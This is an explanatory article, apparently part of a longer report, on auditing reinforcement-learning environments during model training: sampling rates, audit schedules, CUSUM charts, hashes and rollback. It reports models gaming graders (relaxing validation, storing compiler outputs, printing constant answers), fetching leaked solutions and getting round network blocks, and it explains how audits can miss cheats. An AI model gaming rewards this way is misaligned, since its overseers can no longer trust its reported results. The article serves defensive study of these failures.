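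Two teams have described in detail how they kept auditing while a model trained. The phone maker Xiaomi livestreamed the training of two models, MiMo-V2.6-Pro (1.02 trillion parameters) and MiMo-V2.6-Flash (310 billion), according to TechNode's *Xiaomi livestreams MiMo-V2.6 reinforcement-learning runs* (2026). Xiaomi's technical report, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), explains the audits. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company General Reasoning trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as a team of up to nine agents. General Reasoning used 147 environments, including public ones from Xiaomi and others.

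### An old flaw and a new model

In the first section's formula, an environment's behaviour B stays the same as long as C, W, D, T and S do. But a model starts to try different actions during training, and some may earn scores that no auditor has seen.

Suppose a coding task's solution is still in an old branch of its repository. If the model looks there in one attempt in 10,000 during the audit, a sample of 200 rollouts has about a 2% chance of including such an attempt. Every attempt that copies the solution passes, so training makes copying more common. Once the model copies in 5% of attempts, a sample of 59 rollouts has a 95% chance of including one, even though the environment hasn't changed.

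Xiaomi saw a model's behavior shift in this way when it trained Flash on coding tasks without a second model to review the patches. Training pushed Flash to pass more tests, and it increasingly suppressed errors, relaxed validation checks and changed settings just for the evaluation.

### What a single audit finds and misses

Rajan's study of 49 coding tasks shows how much the result of a one-time audit depends on chance and on the attacker. The first version, from June 2026, reported that 14 tasks (28.6%) accepted wrong patches. The November version lowered the count to the 11 tasks described earlier, because the attacker's supposed exploits on the other three were correct fixes.

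The stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found 28, 29 and 28 exploitable tasks in three runs with the same instructions. Together the runs found 35 different tasks, so each run missed at least six that the same model could exploit. These figures may overstate the danger in training, because the attacker saw the first 30 lines of the correct fix. Without those lines, the average share of tasks it exploited fell from 57.8% to 32.0%.

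Repairs also need an audit. Rajan had a language model write tests to block the exploits, but 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result rejected the correct fix. In one run, a model judge classified seven of eight exploitable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, another set of coding tasks, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, but Sonnet 5.5 still found exploits in 23 of 100 tasks that Rajan sampled from the new version.

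A one-time audit can show that a flaw exists, but someone has to examine rollouts from training to find out how often a later model uses it.

### Xiaomi's agents that tried to cheat

Xiaomi began by checking the tests for its coding tasks. A coding agent attempted each task four times, and an auditing agent compared the patches with the task description, the tests and the reference solution. The tests might be too lenient if a patch passed but the auditor thought it was wrong, or too strict if a patch failed but looked right. Where a reference solution existed, Xiaomi also ran the tests eight times to check that the results were stable.

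Earlier experiments had shown that agents often looked up answers. One agent, asked to fix a bug in pytest, a testing tool, installed a newer version and read the repaired code. Others downloaded corrected files or read the discussion of the original bug. Xiaomi therefore removed later commits, build logs and leftover files that could reveal a solution, and restricted the containers' network access. It also trained the model on examples in which the model recognised and corrected this kind of faulty reasoning.

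Xiaomi then used a "hack agent" to search the environments for remaining ways to cheat. Xiaomi gave it examples from the earlier experiments, but the agent also found many new methods that the clean-up had missed. Xiaomi fixed those and ran the agent again, which exposed more. Xiaomi tracked the share of environments found hackable over these rounds and stopped when the agent could no longer find a successful exploit in any of them.

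Repeating the search until it fails is a stronger test than running a fixed list of scripted cheats. But a result of zero still depends on the attacker, as it did in Rajan's study.

### Taking away the reward

Xiaomi expected the model to find shortcuts that the hack agent had missed, so it regularly audited saved rollouts during training and used the findings to improve the environments. For most coding tasks, a model grader also compared the 16 attempts in each group that had both passes and failures. If the grader confirmed that an attempt relied on a leaked or outside answer, the training software set that attempt's reward to zero before calculating the advantages.

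Suppose four of 16 attempts pass, and one of the four copied a leaked solution. Xiaomi calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the average reward, without dividing by the standard deviation. The average is initially 0.25, so each passing attempt has an advantage of +0.75. Correcting the copied attempt's reward to zero lowers the average to about 0.19. The other three passing attempts then have an advantage of +0.81, while the copied one has −0.19, the same as the failures. A further step moves some of the positive advantage towards the better patches. If Xiaomi had discarded the copied attempt instead, training would have stopped rewarding it but would not have discouraged it.

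The correction doesn't always work. If the copied solution was the only one that passed, all 16 rewards become zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If the grader's output is unusable, training uses the original advantages. A patch that passes weak tests without using a leaked answer still counts as a pass, though it may receive less credit than a better patch.

Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training for both models. Each training step used about 25,000 attempts, so 2% would be about 500 per step. Pro's reinforcement learning cost $2.6 million. Grading accounted for 12.7% of that, or roughly $330,000, though this also paid for judging the quality of honest work.

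### Avalon-M1's four checks

General Reasoning audited its environments before training and then every one to three days while training ran. Each round covered 10,000 to 100,000 sessions. Software recorded each session, including every tool result, every error and the reason the session ended, and ran four kinds of check on the records. The table pairs each check with a closely related problem and the number of environments in which the team fixed it.

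| Check | What it looks for | Related problem | Environments fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariants | more than one final result, results accepted after the end, infinite or undefined rewards | repeat submissions graded again | 48 |
| Health rates | sessions lost to software or infrastructure errors | failures that ended sessions early | 49 |
| Signatures | commands that read grader files or fetch code, and feedback that resembles the answer | reference answers or hidden test names shown to the model | 60 |
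| Scores | many sessions with exactly the same score, and the three best sessions in each environment | a constant answer that earned much of the available score | 16 |

For the three best sessions, the team rebuilt the submitted work from the record of edits and checked what the work did. The team also confirmed every finding in the raw logs before acting on it. In total, the team merged 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories.

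A round of 10,000 sessions averages 68 per environment. With 68 sessions, there is about a 97% chance of seeing a fault that affects 5% of sessions, but only about a 50% chance of seeing one that affects 1%. With 100,000 sessions, or 680 per environment, the 1% fault would almost certainly appear.

The sessions were not evenly spread, however, because the training software favoured environments whose average scores were changing fastest. If the model discovered a way to cheat in one environment and its scores there jumped, that environment would tend to get more sessions. This would make the cheating easier to notice but also give the model more practice at it.

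### Flaws that were there from the start

Many kinds of problem were first found in rollouts rather than in code review. Zarov and colleagues conclude that the most thorough way to audit an environment is to train a model in it.

In one environment, agents had to write a database server in Rust. One submission was a Rust program that just started a server written in Python. A sandbox was supposed to prevent this, but it had never worked on the company's machines, and the grader had run without it and given no warning.

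In another environment, agents had to write a C compiler. To stop them from storing the right outputs in advance, the grader tested each compiler on altered copies of the public test programs, but it changed only names and spacing. One agent ran an existing compiler on the public programs, stored the outputs and wrote code that looked them up while ignoring names and spacing. Its code matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247 points, compared with 289 for the best honest attempt.

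The score check was especially useful for catching cruder tricks. In an environment for running WebAssembly programs, 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly 28.74 points. A submission could earn that score, three quarters of the best honest result, by printing "error" for every program.

In 519 of 2,698 coding tasks that Xiaomi had released (19%), the team also found the solution on the main branch of the repository inside the sandbox. Xiaomi had reported removing later commits from every task, and its hack agent had finished without finding an exploit. The agent may have missed the branch, or somebody may have restored it while preparing the tasks for release. Either way, Xiaomi's clean result did not hold for the copies that General Reasoning used.

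### Repairs that led to new cheats

After the team removed later commits from OpenSWE, another public set of coding tasks, agents in 24 of 66 sessions fetched the repository or the fix from GitHub instead. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026) describes a similar case in which the Qwen team at Alibaba blocked certain GitHub actions and agents tried other commands. In both cases, an audit that checked only the blocked method would have reported success.

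General Reasoning could not block network access in every environment, because some download software during setup. It moved the network rules outside the sandbox, where agents could not edit them, and tightened them after setup, before an agent's first command. Even an approved package index needed restrictions, because it might supply a later version of the code the agent was supposed to fix.

Fixes can also make a grader reject good work. The team corrected 23 environments for problems such as blocking honest programs or hiding their results. Each repaired version therefore needs to go through the original audit's tests again. Zarov and colleagues also recommend checking that empty, constant and always-failing submissions score about zero.

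### What a share below 2% leaves out

Xiaomi's figure counts cheating that its grader recognised and confirmed. If there are no false alarms,

detected share = true share × fraction of cheating that the detector recognises

A detected share of 2% means a true share of 2% if the detector recognises all cheating, 4% if it recognises half, and 20% if it recognises a tenth. The fraction it recognises can also fall as the model learns. Suppose that 2% of attempts involve cheating early in training and the detector recognises 90% of them. Later, 9% involve cheating but the detector recognises only 20% of those. The detected share is 1.8% both times, although cheating has more than quadrupled.

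Taking away the reward may contribute to such a fall, because it discourages cheating that the grader detects, while training continues to reinforce any it misses.

The measured rate of cheating also depends on how cheating is defined. Rajan examined 873 attempts from the training data of a coding model called SWE-agent-LM-32B. All had passed their tests, but 169 (19.4%) behaved differently from the correct fix on a case described in the bug report. Many of these differences were harmless. Models, not people, reviewed the cases, and the first judged 60 attempts (6.9%) to be wrong. After a second model reviewed the same evidence, the rate was 6.4% counting only attempts that both judged wrong, and 10.5% counting those that either did.

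One of the wrong patches contained an exception for the exact value the test checked. That patch needed no leaked answer, so Xiaomi's grader might not have given it zero reward. The models and tasks were different, so Rajan's rate can't be used to correct Xiaomi's, but it shows how much a count of leaked answers could miss.

A developer can estimate what fraction of cheats a detector misses by adding known cheats to the rollouts under review. If the detector flags 80 of 100, it catches about 80% of cheats like those. It probably catches a smaller share of new kinds of cheats, so people should also read a random sample of the passing attempts it didn't flag.

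### Which checks would reveal a changed environment

The published findings mostly concern flaws that were already in the environments. The same checks might detect some changes that come from outside, but would miss others. The table applies Avalon-M1's checks to changes discussed in earlier sections.

| Change | Check most likely to notice it | How it could escape |
|---|---|---|
| A website or package disappears | health rates | the environment returns a zero instead of an error |
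| An expired certificate makes every solution fail | identical scores | the task looks too hard for the model |
| Someone plants a wrong answer in the answer file | review of the best sessions | the three sessions reviewed were honest |
| Agents leave notes on a shared server | signatures | nobody listed that server as suspicious |
| A model judge begins to favour long answers | none directly | the scores still look normal |

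Reviewing the best sessions works well when scores vary widely, as they did for the C compiler. In a pass-or-fail environment, thousands of attempts may share the top score. If one pass in five is wrong, a random sample of three passes has a 49% chance of including at least one wrong pass. The chance falls to about 3% if one pass in a hundred is wrong.

Zarov and colleagues report that the false zeros in the table's first row were related to what the agents did during Avalon-M1's training, so the zeros biased training as well as adding noise.

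Re-scoring a fixed set of saved attempts, as with a model judge, can show whether the environment or the model has changed. A lasting change in the saved scores points to the environment. If all the saved scores stay the same but cheating increases in new rollouts, the model has probably found an old flaw. Xiaomi's eight test runs before training could be used this way if somebody repeated them during training.

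Rescoring saved attempts detects only changes that affect their scores, so it would miss a new web page that misleads the model before it submits anything. A developer can check for such changes by replaying the recorded actions in a fresh environment and comparing its output at each step with the original output.

Xiaomi needed these checks less because it had removed many of the outside inputs. Its office-work environments used local imitations of real software and reset to a fixed starting state for each rollout, and Xiaomi ran the judge itself. Most of General Reasoning's environments allowed little or no network access, but some still needed to download packages or models.

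General Reasoning also checked directly for altered files. At setup, a server outside the sandbox recorded the compilers and other tools inside it, along with the files used for grading. Before giving credit, the server compared this record with the current files. This check can detect changes an agent made during a session, but not a poisoned package already installed at setup, because the package would be part of the record. Detecting that requires the image digest from the original audit.

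## How often to audit, and what each schedule buys

Zarov and colleagues ran software over 10,000 to 100,000 sessions every one to three days. A team that has less computing power, or relies on people to read rollouts, must decide how often to audit and how much to read each time. An invented environment with round numbers shows the effects of those choices.

### The average delay

Suppose the environment produces 500 rollouts a day, all clean at first. On some unknown day something changes, and from then on a share p of the rollouts is bad. Every Δ = 2 days, auditors read n = 20 rollouts chosen at random from the newest ones. By the sampling formula from the first section, an audit after the change catches it with probability

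q = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The change is equally likely to happen at any moment between two audits, so the next audit comes Δ/2 later on average. It may miss the change. Getting one success takes 1/q audits on average, just as getting a six takes six throws of a die on average. That makes 1/q − 1 misses, and each miss adds another Δ. The average delay is therefore

Δ/2 + Δ(1/q − 1) = Δ(1/q − 1/2)

If p is 10%, q is 0.88 and the average delay is about 1.3 days. The environment produces 50 bad rollouts a day, so the model trains on about 64 before anyone notices. If p is 1%, q is only 0.18 and the delay is about 10 days, but the environment produces only 5 bad rollouts a day, so the model trains on about 50.

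The rarer fault lasts almost eight times as long and does slightly less damage, at least by this count. When p is small, q is close to np, so the delay is close to Δ/(np). If the environment produces R rollouts a day, the number of bad ones in that time is

Rp × Δ/(np) = RΔ/n

and p has dropped out. The auditors read 20 of every 1,000 rollouts, a fraction f of 2%, and RΔ/n is 1/f, or 50. Each bad rollout has a 2% chance of being one that somebody reads, so about 50 go by before that happens, whether they take a week or a year.

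The next table compares three schedules that all read 2% of the rollouts.

| Schedule | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 rollouts every day | 1.0 days, 52 bad | 10 days, 50 bad | 100 days, 50 bad |
| 20 every two days | 1.3 days, 64 bad | 10 days, 50 bad | 100 days, 50 bad |
| 140 every two weeks | 7.0 days, 350 bad | 11.5 days, 58 bad | 100 days, 50 bad |

Frequent small audits are much better against a large change but make almost no difference against a rare one. To reduce exposure to a rare fault, auditors have to read more rollouts. If each rollout takes 15 minutes to read, reading ten a day takes two and a half hours. Halving the exposure from 50 to 25 means reading twenty a day, which takes five hours.

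A change can also go undetected for longer than average. At p = 1%, there is a 13% chance that ten audits in a row all miss it. At any small p, the chance that 200 bad rollouts all go unread is 0.98^200, or about 2%. For the backdoors described in the first section, 200 poisoned samples were enough.

### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the sampled rollouts are independent, that reviewers recognise every bad one, and that the change lasts, with p constant.

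If reviewers recognise only half of the bad rollouts, exposure to a rare fault roughly doubles, from 50 to 100, because only 1% of bad rollouts now lead to a discovery. Faults can also cluster in a few tasks, and p can rise as the model learns to exploit them.

A change that doesn't last causes a different problem, because somebody who knows the schedule can undo it before each audit.

### Fixed days or random times

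Suppose the auditors instead audit at random, with a 1-in-48 chance each hour. They still audit every two days on average, but the average delay rises to Δ/q. That is 2.3 days, or 114 bad rollouts, at p = 10%, and 11 days, or 55 bad rollouts, at p = 1%. The delay is a day longer because the gaps between audits are uneven, and a change is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one.

In return for the extra day, random audits protect against a supplier who restores the original file before every scheduled audit. If the bad file is in place 90% of the time, random audits at p = 10% still find it after about 2.5 days on average.

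Auditing at a random moment within each two-day period is a compromise. The average delay is 1.4 days at p = 10%, barely longer than with fixed audits, but a supplier who notices an audit early in the period knows there won't be another until the period ends.

US nursing homes seem to adjust their care to the timing of inspections. Inspectors arrive unannounced, but 74% of inspections come between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2026) found that homes put less effort into care just after an inspection and more as the next one approached, and that patients' survival followed the same pattern. In the paper's model, making the timing unpredictable would save as many additional lives as increasing the number of inspections by 10%. But regulators would have 2.7% less information about the homes in an average week, because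 some gaps between inspections would be long.

The hourly draw avoids this pattern because the chance of an audit in the next hour is the same whether the last one was an hour or a week ago. *Statistical Constraints* (2014), which plans visits for a team of five inspectors, requires roughly exponential gaps between inspections for this reason.

Unannounced audits don't always catch violations sooner than announced ones. In *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2010) calculated how long an illegal activity at a nuclear storage site would go undetected. With one perfect inspection during the year and an operator who must choose a starting date in advance, the best random timing gives an expected detection time of about 4.4 months. If the operator can wait to see when the inspector comes, the expected time rises to six months. An inspection announced for the middle of the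 year does just as well, since an activity that starts in January is found in June and one that starts just after the inspection is found at the end of the year.

Announced visits work there because the activity stays detectable until somebody looks. A complete log gives a training team some of the same advantage. A supplier who restores the file before an audit cannot remove the bad rollouts from the log, so auditors can still find them by drawing their 20 rollouts from everything produced since the last audit. The first sample after the change may include rollouts from before it, so the average delay rises to 2.0 days (98 bad rollouts) at p = 10% and to 11 days (55 bad rollouts) at p = 1%. Random visits remain useful for checking things the log doesn't record, such as whether one container can read another's files.

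Ball and Knoepfle (2023), in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, found that even when surprise helps, there is reason to space inspections out, because if an inspection can overlook evidence of past neglect, another one soon after a pass will probably give the same result. When the worker's main task is to prevent a breakdown and inspections are fairly precise, the cheapest schedule in their model has a period with no inspections after each one, then a constant chance of another. The argument applies to rereading the same code with the same tools, but it is weaker for rollouts because every audit reads new ones.

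### Dodge's plan for a production line

All these schedules read at the same rate whatever the auditors find. In 1943 Harold Dodge proposed a plan for factories that adjusts the rate. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describes its two steps:

1. Inspect every item until i in a row are good.
2. Then inspect only a fraction f, chosen without bias. As soon as one of those is bad, go back to inspecting everything.

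If a steady share p of items is bad, the long-run share that the inspectors examine is

F = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i)

and if they replace every bad item they find with a good one, the share still bad afterwards is p(1 − F). With i = 100 and f = 2%, the plan gives these results:

| Bad before inspection | Inspected | Bad after inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.2% | 0.10% |
| 1% | 5.3% | 0.95% |
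| 3% | 30% | 2.1% |
| 10% | 99.9% | 0.01% |

The share of outgoing items that are faulty never goes much above 2.1%, however bad the incoming items are. Fewer faulty items get through from a very faulty process than from a moderately faulty one, because a very faulty process almost never produces 100 good items in a row, so the inspectors keep checking everything.

In the invented environment, a jump to p = 10% during the sampling step would take about a day to find on average. Dodge also chose f to keep the chance of missing such a jump throughout the next N items, (1 − fp)^N, below a chosen level. With f = 2% and p = 10%, that chance falls to 5% after about 1,500 rollouts, or three days.

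The plan is weaker against a 1% fault. At that rate, 100 rollouts have a 37% chance of containing nothing bad, and full inspection would end after about 173 rollouts on average with the fault still there. Dodge's inspectors remove bad items without necessarily repairing the machine, but a training team should find the cause before it resumes sampling. It should also see 299 clean rollouts first, because a remaining 1% fault has a 95% chance of showing up in that many.

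The 2.1% limit also depends on p staying constant. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit when p varies, but the limit is higher. Hryniewicz describes the worst case as an "evil demon" that knows what the inspectors are doing. The demon sends 100 good items during full inspection and only bad ones during sampling. On average, the first bad item the inspectors examine is the 50th, so 49 of every 150 items, or 33%, are bad and get through. An environment that could detect full inspection could do the same, which is another reason to review saved records.

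Full inspection of 100 rollouts takes 25 hours at 15 minutes each, and a single bad rollout or reviewer's mistake is enough to trigger it. Dodge and Torrey's 1951 revision keeps sampling after one bad item and returns to full inspection only if another turns up soon after. Because that plan reacts slowly when quality suddenly drops, another version also inspects the four items immediately after a bad one. An AI lab could have a language model do the full inspection and have people review only the rollouts it flags, but problems the model can't detect would then be missed throughout the streak.

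### Cumulative sums

Software can also monitor statistics that training already produces, such as the share of sessions that end in an error. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small departures from normal, so a change too small to notice in one day's data becomes visible over several days.

Suppose the developer takes one reading a day, scaled so that it has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 while nothing has changed. To detect a rise of one standard deviation, the developer keeps a running total S and updates it with each new reading x:

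new S = max(0, old S + x − 0.5)

Under normal conditions, subtracting 0.5 from each reading brings the total back towards zero. The total can't fall below zero, so a long quiet period does not delay a later alarm. Readings of 1.2, 0.7, 1.5 and 0.9 would look ordinary one at a time, but together they raise the total from 0 to 2.3. The developer investigates when the total passes a threshold h. A second total, with the signs reversed, detects a fall in the readings.

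A higher threshold, h, gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. In the approximation from *Quickest Change Point Detection with Measurements over a Lossy Link* (2025), h should be the natural logarithm of the time allowed between false alarms, and the delay is about h/I readings, where I is the information one reading carries about the change. For a rise of one standard deviation, I is 0.5.

| Allowed average time between false alarms | h | Delay |
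|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 4.6 | about 9 days |
| 1,000 days | 6.9 | about 14 days |

Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds only about five days to the detection delay. A rule that waits for a single reading above three standard deviations gives a false alarm about every 740 days and takes about 44 days to detect the same rise. A CUSUM with the same allowance takes about 13 days. The survey *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) reports that no method has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM in the limit of very rare false alarms.

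A team with many environments needs the higher threshold. General Reasoning used 147 environments. With one chart for each, a false alarm every 100 days per chart would mean one or two false alarms a day in total. One every 1,000 days per chart would mean about one a week. Taking a reading every two days would halve the work and double the delay.

If each reading costs money, for instance because a person must review it, the developer can use earlier results to decide when to take the next one. Banerjee and Veeravalli (2012), in *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings*, found that a CUSUM that schedules readings this way performs significantly better than skipping readings at random.

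Average reward is a poor statistic to chart, because it normally rises during training, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that it also rises when the model games the grader. The error rate and the scores of a fixed set of saved attempts are better choices. A chart takes very few resources to run, but it does not detect a fault that leaves its statistic unchanged, and someone has to spend time explaining each alarm.

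### Hashes at every start

The developer can avoid the delay for changes to files by checking, at the start of every rollout, that the hashes of the environment's code, packages and stored answers match those from the audit. If they don't match, the rollout stops before the model sees the change. In the formula, q is then 1 and the gap between checks is one rollout, so a change that affects one rollout in a million is as easy to catch as one that affects all of them.

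The main drawback of hashing the image for every rollout is the time it takes. A machine that hashes 500 megabytes a second needs four seconds for a two-gigabyte image, so 500 rollouts a day take about half an hour of machine time. Authorised edits also fail the check until somebody audits and approves them.

Hashes still miss changes in external state and triggers that were already in the audited code. The developer depends on samples, charts and direct tests to detect those, and these methods take longer.

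### Auditing before the model learns

In the examples so far, the model trains on each rollout before the auditors read any. Suppose the developer instead holds back each two-day batch of 1,000 rollouts, reads 20 of them, and discards the batch if any of the 20 is bad. At p = 10%, the number of bad rollouts that reach the model falls from 98 to about 20 on average. At p = 1%, it falls only from 55 to about 45, because most batches with ten bad rollouts pass the audit.

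Holding rollouts back means either that training waits or that the model learns from attempts by a version of itself up to two days old. Smaller batches reduce this problem. An automatic check can also run on individual rollouts before each update, as the model grader in *MiMo-V2.6* did.

Li, Wang and colleagues (*Audit Where Hacks Pay*, 2026) tested how many such checks it takes to stop a model from cheating. In one environment, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved programming problems and could pass by writing its own test function, which the grader then ran. A stronger check used each problem's real tests. They started with a version of the model that already cheated in about a quarter of its attempts and trained it for 40 more steps. Before each update, they applied the stronger check to about a third of the passing attempts and penalised the cheats it caught.

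| Attempts checked | Cheating in the last ten steps |
|---|---|
| none | 53% |
| single passes at random | 46–56% |
| whole groups in random order | 36–52% |
| whole groups, fewest passes first | close to zero |

The last method used about half as many checks as the random ones because it needed fewer as cheating declined. It works because GRPO gives a success a larger advantage when fewer other attempts in its group succeed. In a group of 16, a cheat has an advantage of +3.75 if it is the only pass and +0.56 if it is one of 12 passes.

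The size of the penalty also mattered. A pass earned 3.5 and an ordinary failure 0.5. If all the passes in a group are cheats and each is marked down to 0.5, every reward is equal and the model learns nothing from that group. Li and colleagues instead gave a caught cheat −2.5, which exactly reverses the advantages in such a group. When they checked every pass but gave caught cheats 0.5, cheating in the last ten steps still ranged from 1% to 21% across three runs, whereas with −2.5 it disappeared.

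Even with the better method, checking a tenth of the passes was too little and cheating stayed at 40–45%, but checking a fifth was enough. Reading 20 random rollouts at the start of these runs, when a quarter of attempts were bad, would have had a 99.7% chance of exposing the problem. Finding a fault takes far fewer checks than training the model out of exploiting it, so a developer who finds one should stop and repair the environment instead of relying on sampled penalties.

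Li and colleagues used models of 3 and 4 billion parameters in two environments, with a stronger check that they treated as reliable. If such a check wrongly failed an honest answer, that answer would also receive the −2.5.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) uses a gentler correction for models trained on human preferences. A trained auditor estimates how likely each answer is to be genuine, and the training software multiplies the reward by a power of that estimate. If the power is 2, a reward of 0.9 with an estimate of 0.5 becomes 0.9 × 0.5², or about 0.23. This adjusts the reward for every answer instead of passing or failing each one, but it also reduces the reward for honest work when the auditor is uncertain. The auditor is not updated while the model trains, which keeps the rewards stable but means that any type of hack it cannot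 detect will go undetected for the rest of the run.

### Version logs and rollback

No audit schedule stops every bad rollout from reaching the model, so the developer needs a way to undo the training. *What Broke & Why* recommends saving each rollout in full, with each part of its reward and any flags for suspicious behaviour, so that people can go back and ask new questions about earlier runs.

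To make a rollback possible, each record should also include the version of the model that made the attempt and everything the environment used: the image digest, the judge's identifier, the simulated date and the hash of each file it fetched. If the auditors find a bad page on day 22, they can search the log for its hash and see that it first appeared on day 12. The developer then restores the copy of the model saved on day 11 and repeats the training with the page repaired.

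Without the log, the obvious restore point would be the last clean audit, which could easily have come after the fault appeared. At p = 1%, an audit of 20 rollouts misses the fault 82% of the time. The audit on day 20 would probably have been clean, and a model restored from that day would already have trained on the bad page for more than a week.

Logs of 500 rollouts a day for 90 days, at 200 kilobytes per rollout, take only 9 gigabytes. Copies of the model are much larger. The weights of a 100-billion-parameter model take 200 gigabytes at two bytes each, so 90 daily copies need 18 terabytes, and resuming training exactly also requires the optimiser's state. Keeping daily copies for only a month would save two thirds of that space. At p = 1%, 15 audits over about 30 days give a 95% chance of finding the change, so a clean copy would usually still exist. Rarer faults take longer to find,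 so the developer should also keep some older copies, including the one from before training began.

The biggest drawback of going back from day 22 to day 11 is losing 11 days of training to remove the effect of about 50 bad rollouts. If the model was also learning in a hundred other environments, it loses that progress too. The developer could first compare the current model with the day-11 copy on tasks where the fault would matter. If the two behave alike and the change was accidental, it may be reasonable to repair the environment and continue training. The comparison is much less reassuring if somebody planted the page on purpose, because the test would reveal a backdoor only if it included the backdoor's signal.
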